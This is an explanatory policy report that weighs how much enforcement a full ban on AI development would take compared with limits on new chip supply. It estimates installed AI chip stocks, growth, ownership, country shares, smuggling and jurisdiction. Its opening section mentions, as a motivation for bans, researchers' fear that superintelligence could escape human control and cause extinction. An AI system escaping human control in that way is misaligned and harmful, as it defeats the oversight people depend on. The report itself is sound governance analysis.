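# How Much Enforcement It Would Take to Stop AI Development, Given the Chips Already in Use

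## Limits on new chips and bans that reach existing ones

Governments can restrain the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the specialised chips it runs on. A supply restriction limits the making, sale or export of new AI chips but does not affect chips already sold. A full ban prohibits further advances in AI and also covers installed chips, which the authorities would supervise, switch off or destroy. The United States already restricts supply through export controls on chips bound for China. Full bans have only been proposed, mostly by researchers who fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, could escape human control and cause human extinction. Whether a full ban would take vastly more enforcement than a supply restriction, as many people assume, depends on how many chips exist, who has them, and how many a government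 could miss without the ban failing.

### What AI chips do and how to count them

An AI chip, or accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, is a processor for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. An H100 cost around $30,000 in mid-2025, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chips of its class do AI work tens to thousands of times faster than an ordinary computer processor. Developers connect thousands of them into a cluster that can work on one task.

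Training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, is the most demanding stage. For a leading model, it occupies a very large cluster for months. Developers then refine the model in post-training. Inference is the running of the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. A single copy needs far less hardware than training did, though a popular product runs many copies at once. A government that acts before anyone has trained a dangerous model can concentrate on large training runs. If it acts afterwards, it has to control inference too, and on many more machines.

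The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. This is easy to confuse with hardware speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^25 FLOP as a possible ceiling for a training run. A cluster that sustained 10^18 operations per second would reach that ceiling in 10^7 seconds, or just under four months. A cluster ten times as fast would take about twelve days.

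Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of their total computing power. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses published specifications, and actual performance can differ.

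Computing power, or compute, is the input to AI that governments can count most easily. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the other two technical inputs, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a dataset or a training method and send it abroad while keeping the original, but a chip is a physical object that a supplier can refuse to hand over. Inspectors can measure a chip's capacity, large clusters draw conspicuous amounts of power, and a handful of firms dominate several steps of chip manufacturing. This all applies to industrial-scale hardware, but some narrow models with dangerous abilities need little compute, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, so rules about large clusters would not catch them.

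The installed base is all the AI chips already sold and still usable, wherever they are, and new supply is what manufacturers add in a given period. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents. Roughly two thirds of the installed base at the end of that year was therefore supplied during the year. A worldwide halt to sales on 1 January 2025 would have prevented that growth, but a halt on 31 December would have left the whole stock in place.

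### From export limits to destruction

The mildest measure is an export limit, which bars only some buyers from purchasing chips. It changes who gets the chips, but world production can keep growing.

A halt to all new chip production would cut off supply to every buyer at once. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, call this a Chip Production Moratorium. Advanced chips come from a few dozen specialised factories, known as fabs, and rival states could use satellite images or electricity consumption to check for themselves that a fab was idle. A milder option is to let production continue while inspectors track each chip to its destination. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty from the same website as the book supplement, treats a full halt as a fallback in case tracking fails. Fewer chips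 would go missing under a halt, but any benefits from the unmade chips would be lost.

Neither measure affects chips that are already installed, but supervision does. The authorities have to find these chips, move scattered ones into declared facilities (consolidation), and then check what they are computing. The draft agreement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that campaigns for a halt, takes this approach and would let existing models keep running under inspection.

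The most far-reaching option is to destroy both the advanced chips and the factories that make them, which the AI researcher David Krueger argues for in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026). Governments would buy out the companies and pay a premium to people who hand in unaccounted chips, meaning working chips whose location or use the authorities do not know. The benefit would be a longer breakout time, which is how long a state that abandons an agreement would need to build a prohibited system.

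A halt might have to control more than chips. Barnett and colleagues at MIRI sort the possible interventions into six classes and grade each intervention's technical readiness, from "low", meaning no working prototype exists, to "high", meaning no technological hurdle remains.

| Class of intervention | Example with high readiness | Example with lower readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors | Hardware that reports a chip's location (low) |
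| Chip manufacturing | Shutting down fabs verifiably | Checking that new chips contain the required built-in controls (low) |
| Compute monitoring | Controls at the data centre, such as kill-switches | Controls inside the chip itself (low) |
| Non-compute monitoring | Protected channels for whistleblowers | Automated auditors (low) |
| Limiting proliferation | Limits on the open release of models | Models that run only on particular hardware (low) |
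| Research | Tracking key researchers | Defining and banning research that improves algorithms (medium) |

Chip manufacturing is the only class of measures that affects just the supply of new chips. Location and compute monitoring cover chips already in use, and the remaining classes deal mainly with models and people. The blunt measures in the table are mostly ready, but those that would let chips keep working under remote control mostly are not. Supervision may therefore be a more moderate option for chip owners but harder to engineer than the blunt measures.

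### Slowing and stopping

Stopping AI leaves less room for enforcement failures than slowing a rival does. A policy meant to slow a rival can partly work even if half the forbidden chips get through, because the rival still has fewer than it wanted. But a policy meant to stop AI fails if one developer anywhere finishes the prohibited system.

Critics and defenders of export controls often have different goals in mind. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further. This is a serious objection if the goal is prevention, but someone who wants a few years' delay can accept it and still support the controls.

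The aims also do not correspond neatly to the measures. By default, a halt to chip production only slows AI development, since companies can still research and train new models on the chips they have. But in July 2025, Barnett and colleagues wrote that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips, because the hardware that dangerous AI requires may not exist yet. They said the plan's effectiveness would depend on how soon it began. The stock of chips has grown considerably since then. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated the growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year.

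People who want a full stop usually mean a stop to advances, and many would leave today's chatbots running. But nobody knows how much further development is safe, so the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes that preventing superintelligence for decades in practice means ending all AI research and development.

### The argument that a full ban needs more force

The case for expecting a large difference in enforcement has four premises.

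1. New chips pass through a few companies, so governments can control them at the source.
2. Existing chips are spread among many holders.
3. An attempt to stop AI fails unless it covers nearly all of those chips.
4. A full ban therefore needs much more force than a supply restriction.

The fourth premise is, strictly speaking, the conclusion, but it is treated as a premise here because people who accept the other three still dispute it for separate reasons.

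The main evidence about limits on new chips comes from the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. But having few suppliers does not guarantee control over where the chips end up. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that more than a million Nvidia chips have reached China through gray markets since the US export controls of October 2022. It also reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC.

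Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. But Koopmanschap and Barten are more worried about the remainder, in which hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. They distinguish between tracking new chips, supervising known ones and finding hidden ones, and they expect finding hidden chips to become unworkable first as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls.

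The third premise depends on what a leftover chip can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. On their view, old chips remain dangerous even though new production will soon far outnumber them, because they can still do whatever they could do before. But if a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips to train, a few thousand in a basement cannot produce one. A ban could then miss quite a lot of hardware without failing, for as long as training requires that many chips.

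The fourth premise draws the most criticism. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny. The blogger thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, adds that politicians could abuse such powers to entrench themselves, especially while democracies are weakening, and rejects the comparison with controls on uranium. Scott Alexander responds to such worries in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). He compares the chip rules in a proposal called Plan A to American rules on addictive medicines, which nobody says create a police state even though they require factories and pharmacies to register, keep records and submit to inspection.

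In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* (2026), Krueger argues that a complete stop is easier to enforce than any scheme that permits some AI work and forbids the rest. If some work is permitted, rivals must agree on what is safe and then verify each other's computations indefinitely, and chips can go missing for as long as factories keep making them. But he compares a stop with other ways of reducing the risk to an acceptable level. He could be right about that, and a simple limit on new chip sales could still be easier to enforce than either, though inadequate by his standard.

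### Six measures of enforcement

"Force" in the fourth premise covers burdens that can vary independently. Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish enforcement, which makes people comply, from verification, which checks whether they did, much as withholding tax from wages differs from auditing a return. Both take effort, and the six measures here cover both.

*Sites to reach* is the number of physical places that officials must enter or watch. These are fabs and their main suppliers for a halt to production, while for a full ban they include every building with a cluster above the rule's size limit.

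*Owners to bind* is the number of companies, universities, agencies and individuals who must obey. The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). One order to a cloud company can therefore reach several developers.

*States whose consent is needed* are the governments that must cooperate, willingly or under pressure. The crucial firms in chip production are in a few countries, chiefly Taiwan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. But Scher and colleagues argue that a halt to AI development has to extend to every country.

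*Completeness required* is how much can escape control before the policy fails. For a full ban, the number of H100-equivalents left outside control is a better measure than a percentage, and what matters most is how many of them one actor could gather into a single cluster.

*Duration* is how long the controls must hold. It affects the other measures because algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, lets developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, so the size of cluster that inspectors have to worry about steadily shrinks. A rule that is adequate in its first year may have many gaps by its fifth.

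*Coercion* is how severe the means of enforcement are. They range from licence refusals and paperwork, through inspections, seizures and surveillance of researchers, to sanctions and military attack. Coercion is the hardest of the six to quantify, and harsher measures against property can reduce the need for harsh measures against people. Krueger's plan would scrap hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and he defends it partly by arguing that it would spare the public mass surveillance.

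## How much AI hardware exists

By mid-2026 the installed base had probably grown to a little over 30 million H100-equivalents, from about 20 million at the end of 2025. Outsiders can only estimate these numbers, because chip companies do not consistently publish how many chips they sell. The most complete public estimates come from Epoch AI, which mostly calculates them by dividing a manufacturer's revenue by an estimated price per chip.

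### Working back from revenue

Nvidia is the largest seller, and its accounts are the most informative. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data-centre computing products, which totalled $102.3 billion in the financial year ending January 2025. It subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using what Nvidia's executives have told investors, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated price to estimate how many were sold.

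The weak point in estimating the number of chips from revenue is the assumed price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and the later H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. But Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the same chips. That would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000, which fits Huang's count better. The $5,000 difference in price changes the estimate by about 800,000 chips, roughly half the number OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

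Google's TPUs have to be counted less directly, because through 2025 Google kept them for its own data centres. Google buys them through Broadcom, a chip designer that handles their production. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025, including roughly $13 billion from custom AI chips, of which Google probably paid about $12 billion. TPUs have no public price, so Epoch AI estimates one from the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging and Broadcom's estimated profit margin. A chip that costs $5,000 to make and sells at a 60% margin would cost Google $5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $12,500. The estimate for the TPUv7 is $12,000.

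The evidence on the other four makers in the database is patchier. The Amazon count rests mainly on the company's February 2026 statement that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or switched on. AMD's accounts don't separate its AI chips from ordinary server processors. For Huawei, Epoch combines other analysts' estimates. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, does publish unit sales, which imply that it sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, equivalent to fewer than 30,000 H100s.

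The database omits Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, Intel's Gaudi line, and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI thinks these together probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, though it describes its research on most of them as limited and shallow. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed.

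### How far off the estimates could be

Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two, so the true figure for a given chip could plausibly be a third lower or 50% higher than the central estimate. Some intervals are much narrower than others. For the third quarter of 2024, the interval for sales of H100s and H200s is 676,000 to 930,000, while the interval for Google's TPUv6e, which was just entering production, is 16,000 to 72,000.

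Company disclosures provide a rough check. Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 3 million chips of its newer Blackwell generation outside China by October 2025, and the revenue model's figure was about 15% lower. Amazon's disclosure revealed a larger error. In January 2026 the database put Trainium2 sales at about 2.5 million, with relative confidence that the total was above 2 million. Within weeks, Amazon gave its figure of 1.4 million. A Trainium2 has about two thirds of an H100's speed, so correcting this error removed some 700,000 H100-equivalents, only roughly 5% of the world total at the time.

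Huawei's output is harder to check. The US Commerce Department put it at 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. Epoch AI sides with SemiAnalysis and suggests that the official figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Epoch estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100-equivalents, which is under 3% of the world's stock, but Western governments would struggle to count these chips in any other way.

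Errors of this size matter little for a supply restriction, since officials can stop new chips at the factory without knowing how many old ones exist. They matter much more for a full ban. If inspectors had registered 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, against an estimate of 20 million, the gap of 2 million could be hidden chips or an error in the estimate. A gap that size is more computing power than OpenAI had at the time. Inspectors would need the manufacturers' sales records to tell which it was. Estimates from revenue are accurate enough to plan a ban, but not to confirm that inspectors have found all the chips.

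### Why published totals differ

Published totals range from about 4 million to more than 20 million H100-equivalents, mostly because they cover different dates and makers.

| Date | H100-equivalents | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | A little over 4 million | Nvidia chips sold since 2022, before adding the first Blackwells |
| Mid-2025 | About 12 million | Sales by all tracked makers |
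| End of September 2025 | About 16 million | Sales by all tracked makers |
| January 2026 release | More than 15 million | Sales by five makers, with Nvidia's accounts ending in October 2025 |
| End of 2025 | About 20 million | Sales by all tracked makers |
| Mid-2026 | About 31 million | Projection from the mid-2025 figure |

The first figure is the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for Nvidia. The figure of more than 15 million comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which also covered Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It came out in January 2026, before Nvidia had published accounts for the last months of 2025, when sales were highest. Adding the missing quarter explains most of the gap between 15 and 20 million, and the later addition of Cambricon explains very little of it.

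These are all totals of chips sold, and buyers need time to install them. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025, and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year. If governments had banned sales on the last day of 2025 but left existing chips alone, the computing power in operation would still have risen by a quarter to two thirds as owners installed what they had already bought.

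The totals exclude planned clusters, which can fall behind schedule. Amazon planned to have a million Trainium2 chips at its Indiana site by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images, that about 714,000 were there in late December. The totals do include smuggled chips, because Nvidia's revenue includes sales of those chips wherever they end up.

The figure for mid-2026 is the 12 million sold by mid-2025 multiplied by 2.6, the latest annual growth rate estimated by Li (2026) in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If sales have kept growing at their recent pace, the total will be about 50 million by the end of 2026.

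### Growth and the cost of delay

Epoch's published growth rates also vary with the period and the makers they cover. The computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019, while the total for all makers grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. The most recent estimate measures something slightly different, the computing power of the chips sold in each quarter. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that this had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

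That is down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for H100s. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the change statistically significant. It may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

When quarterly sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total stock grows at the same rate. If the stock doubles every nine months, half of its computing power is always less than nine months old.

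If the stock of AI hardware grows by a factor of *g* each year, halting sales *t* years earlier would have left 1/*g*^*t* as much hardware to control. A halt one year earlier would have left a third as much at the 2025 growth rate, or 38% as much at the more recent rate of 2.6-fold per year. A halt six months earlier would have left about 60% as much.

The stock of AI hardware was roughly 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and is on course to reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. Each month of delay in the second half of 2026 adds at least 2.5 million, which is more than OpenAI's total computing capacity at the end of 2025, estimated by Epoch AI at 1.7 million.

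Inspectors have to find physical chips, and the number of chips grows more slowly than their combined computing power, so tripling that power does not necessarily make enforcement three times as hard. Google's TPUs are an extreme case. From late 2022 to the end of 2024, Google bought about 3.3 million of them, with the combined power of less than a million H100s, according to Epoch AI's figures. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, with the power of 2 million H100s. That is about a quarter as many chips with more than twice the power. Halting earlier would therefore reduce the total computing power by a larger proportion than it would reduce the number of chips to inspect.

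H100-equivalents can also understate what the newest chips add, because how useful a chip is for running AI agents depends on more than its peak arithmetic speed. By Li's measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If a government acted only after someone had trained a dangerous model, it would have to control inference, and a year's delay would make that more difficult than the 2.6-fold figure implies.

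### Electricity

The chips counted in Epoch AI's January 2026 release would alone draw more than 10 gigawatts at full power, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI notes that servers, networking and cooling roughly double a data centre's power draw, which brings the total to more than 20 gigawatts. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the world's AI computing at tens of gigawatts, comparable to what New York state uses.

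Dividing 20 gigawatts among 15 million H100-equivalents gives about 1.3 kilowatts each. The figure is about 1.1 kilowatts for OpenAI's data centres, which have newer chips on average. Epoch AI estimates that the company has 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on a disclosed capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. At 1.1 kilowatts each, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs around 110 megawatts, which is hard to conceal from a power company. A cluster of 100 needs only about 110 kilowatts, which would not stand out in a commercial building.

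AI hardware is becoming more efficient, so its electricity use grows more slowly than its computing power. OpenAI's electrical capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power roughly quadrupled each year. An inspector who watched only electricity meters would underestimate the growth in computing power.

### How fast the stock would shrink

If sales stopped, the number of chips in use would start to fall as chips wore out, so a government might hope to wait instead of seizing them. How long that would take depends on why chips go out of service.

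A typical AI chip probably lasts three to six years, but that figure reflects a market in which some owners retire working chips to free up space and electricity for much better ones. If sales were halted, they would have no replacements, so they would have good reason to keep old chips running and repair broken ones. Accounting lifetimes, the years over which companies spread a chip's cost, are even less helpful because a chip works just as well after its book value reaches zero.

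The remaining cause of chip loss is breakdowns. If, for illustration, 9% of working chips fail each year and nobody repairs them, about 62% (0.91^5) will still work after five years. The table compares this with two cases in which every chip fails after a fixed time, assuming that the stock had been tripling every year before the halt.

| Years after sales stop | 9% fail each year | Every chip lasts 3 years | Every chip lasts 6 years |
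|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 89% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 83% | 67% | 99% |
| 3 | 75% | None | 96% |
| 4 | 69% | None | 89% |
| 5 | 62% | None | 67% |
| 6 | 57% | None | None |

If chips had fixed lifetimes, the stock would barely shrink at first after sales stopped and then fall sharply, because most of the chips are nearly the same age. Real chips' lifetimes vary, but if a government had stopped sales at the end of 2025, few chips would be retired because of age for several years.

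Breakdowns shrink the stock of chips much more slowly than sales expanded it. At a failure rate of 9% a year, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would fall to about 12.5 million by the end of 2030, roughly the total in mid-2025, so five years of breakdowns would undo about six months of sales. Returning to the level of early 2025 would take almost twelve years.

The 9% rate could be too high or too low. Many H100s sit in servers of eight, and owners could slow the decline by using parts from broken servers to repair others. Ageing chips might also fail more often, especially if the factories that supply spare parts had closed. But the rate would have to be far higher than 9% for failures to make enforcement unnecessary within a few years. Even at 20% a year, a third of the stock would still be working after five years.

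Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, but doing so would hardly change the present figures. The Nvidia and Google chips in the database from 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If all of them had already been scrapped, the total for the end of 2025 would be only 8% lower, because later sales were so much larger. After a halt, there would be no new sales to keep shrinking the older chips' share of the total.

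### What counts as an AI chip

These totals count only chips sold for AI work in data centres. Epoch AI leaves out gaming cards, professional graphics cards and the chips in self-driving cars. Gaming cards can do the same kind of arithmetic, and some AI practitioners use them. But Epoch AI considers all the excluded chips minor because close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years has come from data centres.

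Revenue is an unreliable guide to computing power, though. By Epoch's figures, an H20, the weakened chip Nvidia made for China, cost about $12,000 and had 15% of an H100's speed, while a Trainium2 cost Amazon about $4,000 and had 67%. A dollar spent on Trainium2s therefore bought about thirteen times as much computing power as a dollar spent on H20s.

As a rough estimate, including the missing chips would raise the world's total AI computing power by between 7% and a third. The low figure assumes that Nvidia's other products deliver the same computing power per dollar as its data-centre chips. Including them would then raise Nvidia's total by about a ninth, and Nvidia supplies a little over 60% of the world total. But data-centre chips carry very high profit margins, and the B200, a Blackwell chip, sells for about five times what it costs to make. The high figure therefore assumes that gaming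 cards and Nvidia's other products give buyers five times as much computing power per dollar.

Enforcement based on the higher figure would mainly involve many more people. Gaming cards belong to households worldwide and are less suitable for large AI workloads. A ban that covered them would extend to private homes and add little control over the training of leading models. Someone could still put thousands of cards in one building, so a rule based on the total computing power at a site would make more sense than one that covered every card.

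Exempting older data-centre chips from a ban would be safe only while they stayed scattered. Nvidia has sold about a million A100s (the H100's predecessor) and A800s (a version of the A100 for China) since the start of 2022, and together they amount to about 320,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's figures. Exempting them would leave inspectors with about a million fewer chips to check, and the ban would miss less than 2% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. But if one buyer gathered all of them, the resulting cluster would have slightly more computing power than Colossus 1, the data centre in Memphis that Anthropic rents from xAI.

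Phones and laptops are the easiest to exclude. They can run small AI models, but their processors are far less suited to AI than dedicated AI chips are. AI chips also now account for a substantial share of semiconductor revenue. Nvidia's data-centre business alone took in about $200 billion in 2025, Epoch AI estimates, compared with about $800 billion for semiconductors of every kind. Excluding consumer devices would therefore leave inspectors with billions fewer devices to check, while omitting very little of the computing power that could train a leading model.

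## Who holds the hardware and where it is

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of the computing power in existing AI chips, 71% of it at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of those were its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American owners. The argument that a full ban needs far more force assumes instead that existing chips are spread among many holders.

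### How firm the ownership figures are

Nvidia has said only that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. To work out how much each company owns, Epoch AI (2026) relies on analysts' estimates, which it checks against each company's equipment spending. The results could easily be a few percentage points off, but five companies would still own most of the stock. Epoch AI's own newsletter puts their share at "about two-thirds", up from about 60%.

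Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip as belonging to the cloud company that rents it out, and ignores most of the financing behind it. Outside investors own part of some data centres, and others are collateral for loans. These financial arrangements make little difference to an order to switch chips off, which only has to reach the company running them. A government that wanted to buy or destroy the chips would also have to deal with the co-owners and lenders.

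The other 29% of the stock was about 5.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Chinese companies had a little over 1 million, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 600,000. That leaves roughly 4 million for everyone else, including sizeable cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

The computing power held outside the five big companies has been growing even as its share of the world stock shrinks. In early 2024 it was 37% of a stock of less than 7 million H100-equivalents, so at most 2.6 million. By the end of 2025 it had more than doubled. If a ban's success depends on the total amount of computing power that escapes it, the five companies' rising share does not by itself make a ban more likely to succeed.

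### Owners and users

The table shows how much computing power the leading developers were using at the end of 2025, and whose chips they used. The estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which counts research, training and inference together.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
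| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That was 38% of the total if 16 million were running at the time, or about half if slow installation meant that only 12 million were. Epoch AI thinks the share was probably below half, and puts OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%. These figures leave out the chips that cloud companies use to run the developers' models for their own customers. Including those might raise OpenAI's total by about a quarter.

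Much of the remaining computing power does work that has little to do with frontier AI. Meta and Google use large models to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest this took about half of Meta's AI chips. Cloud customers run freely downloadable models, generate images and do biological research.

An order addressed to the five developers would therefore miss at least half of the chips in operation. An order to the five big owners would cover far more, but much of the work it interrupted would be advertising and other uses that few people want to ban. To separate permitted uses from forbidden ones, Google would have to find out what its cloud customers were doing, and about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents them to its own customers, which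 puts another company between the owner and the user.

A list of users would also go out of date faster than a list of owners. In 2026 SpaceX began renting some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, so those chips got new users without being moved or sold.

The use of AI chips may soon be as concentrated as their ownership. In a hypothetical scenario from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. A government acting then would have fewer developers to deal with, though each would control many times more hardware than today.

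### The split by country

Most AI chips are in the United States. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public information on about 500 large systems and found that the United States hosted around 75% of their combined performance in March 2025 and China around 15%. They estimate that their dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's systems and none of Apple's. They still consider the split between countries reliable because they could check it against other data.

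The figures for China are the least certain. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China discloses so little. The size of the US lead also depends on the unit. Pilz and colleagues' percentages use 16-bit arithmetic, which puts the United States ahead by five to one. In H100-equivalents, which also count the faster 8-bit arithmetic that some chips support, the same dataset has 850,000 in the United States and 110,000 in China, or nearly eight to one.

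Newer estimates use customs records. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most chips cross a border to reach their first owner. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, gives the American share of new computing power as 78% for the first half of 2026. It also puts China's share of the chips themselves at about 18%. Chinese chips are weaker on average, so inspectors there would have to check more hardware for the same computing power.

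Customs records are less reliable where goods are smuggled. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling.

Smuggling also helps explain why China has about 10% of computing power by location but little more than 5% by ownership, since the ownership figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Adding its median estimate of 660,000 to the legal total gives about 1.7 million, or between 8% and 9% of the world's stock. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a more recent article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the restricted Nvidia chips in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At 1.1 to 1.3 kilowatts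 each, that would be about 1.2 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, towards the top of Epoch AI's range.

By the customs estimate, the United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI computing power. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover most of the hardware, but it would leave out the other 18%, or about 3.6 million H100-equivalents of the 2025 stock. More countries will probably matter in future. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects totalling almost 24 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, though many such projects may never reach their planned size.

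### Three governments and one chip

If an American company runs a data centre in Norway and rents it to a developer in India, Norway can claim jurisdiction because the chips are on its territory, the United States because the operator is American, and India because the user is Indian. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement covers a similar case, in which a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. It would make each of the three states responsible for preventing its part of the work.

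*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the money invested. Since about 54% of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States, Richardson and colleagues calculate that the US government might claim jurisdiction over roughly 76% of the total, which is the 54% at home plus 48% of the remaining 46%.

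That 54% covers data centres of all kinds, and AI chips are more concentrated in the United States. If 72% of AI computing power is there, and American companies operate 56% of the rest (their share of investment in the foreign projects with reported AI uses), then about 88% of the total is either in the United States or operated by American companies. That share would be about 82% if American companies operated none of the computing power in China. These figures are rough because the data stop in 2024 and are sparse for China, and 36% of the investment had no identifiable operator.

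A claim to jurisdiction is also weaker than control. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish activities in a country from those of firms headquartered there, and argue that neither connection is enough to establish government control. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad, but the building, the power supply and the local police are in the host country. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would usually have to negotiate with the host before acting on its claim.

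Overlapping jurisdiction can help enforce a ban that only switches chips off. The host country can cut the electricity, or the operator's home government can order the company to shut the machines down, and either might be enough. A scheme that lets the chips keep running needs more agreement, because the governments involved have to accept the same list of permitted uses and the same inspectors.

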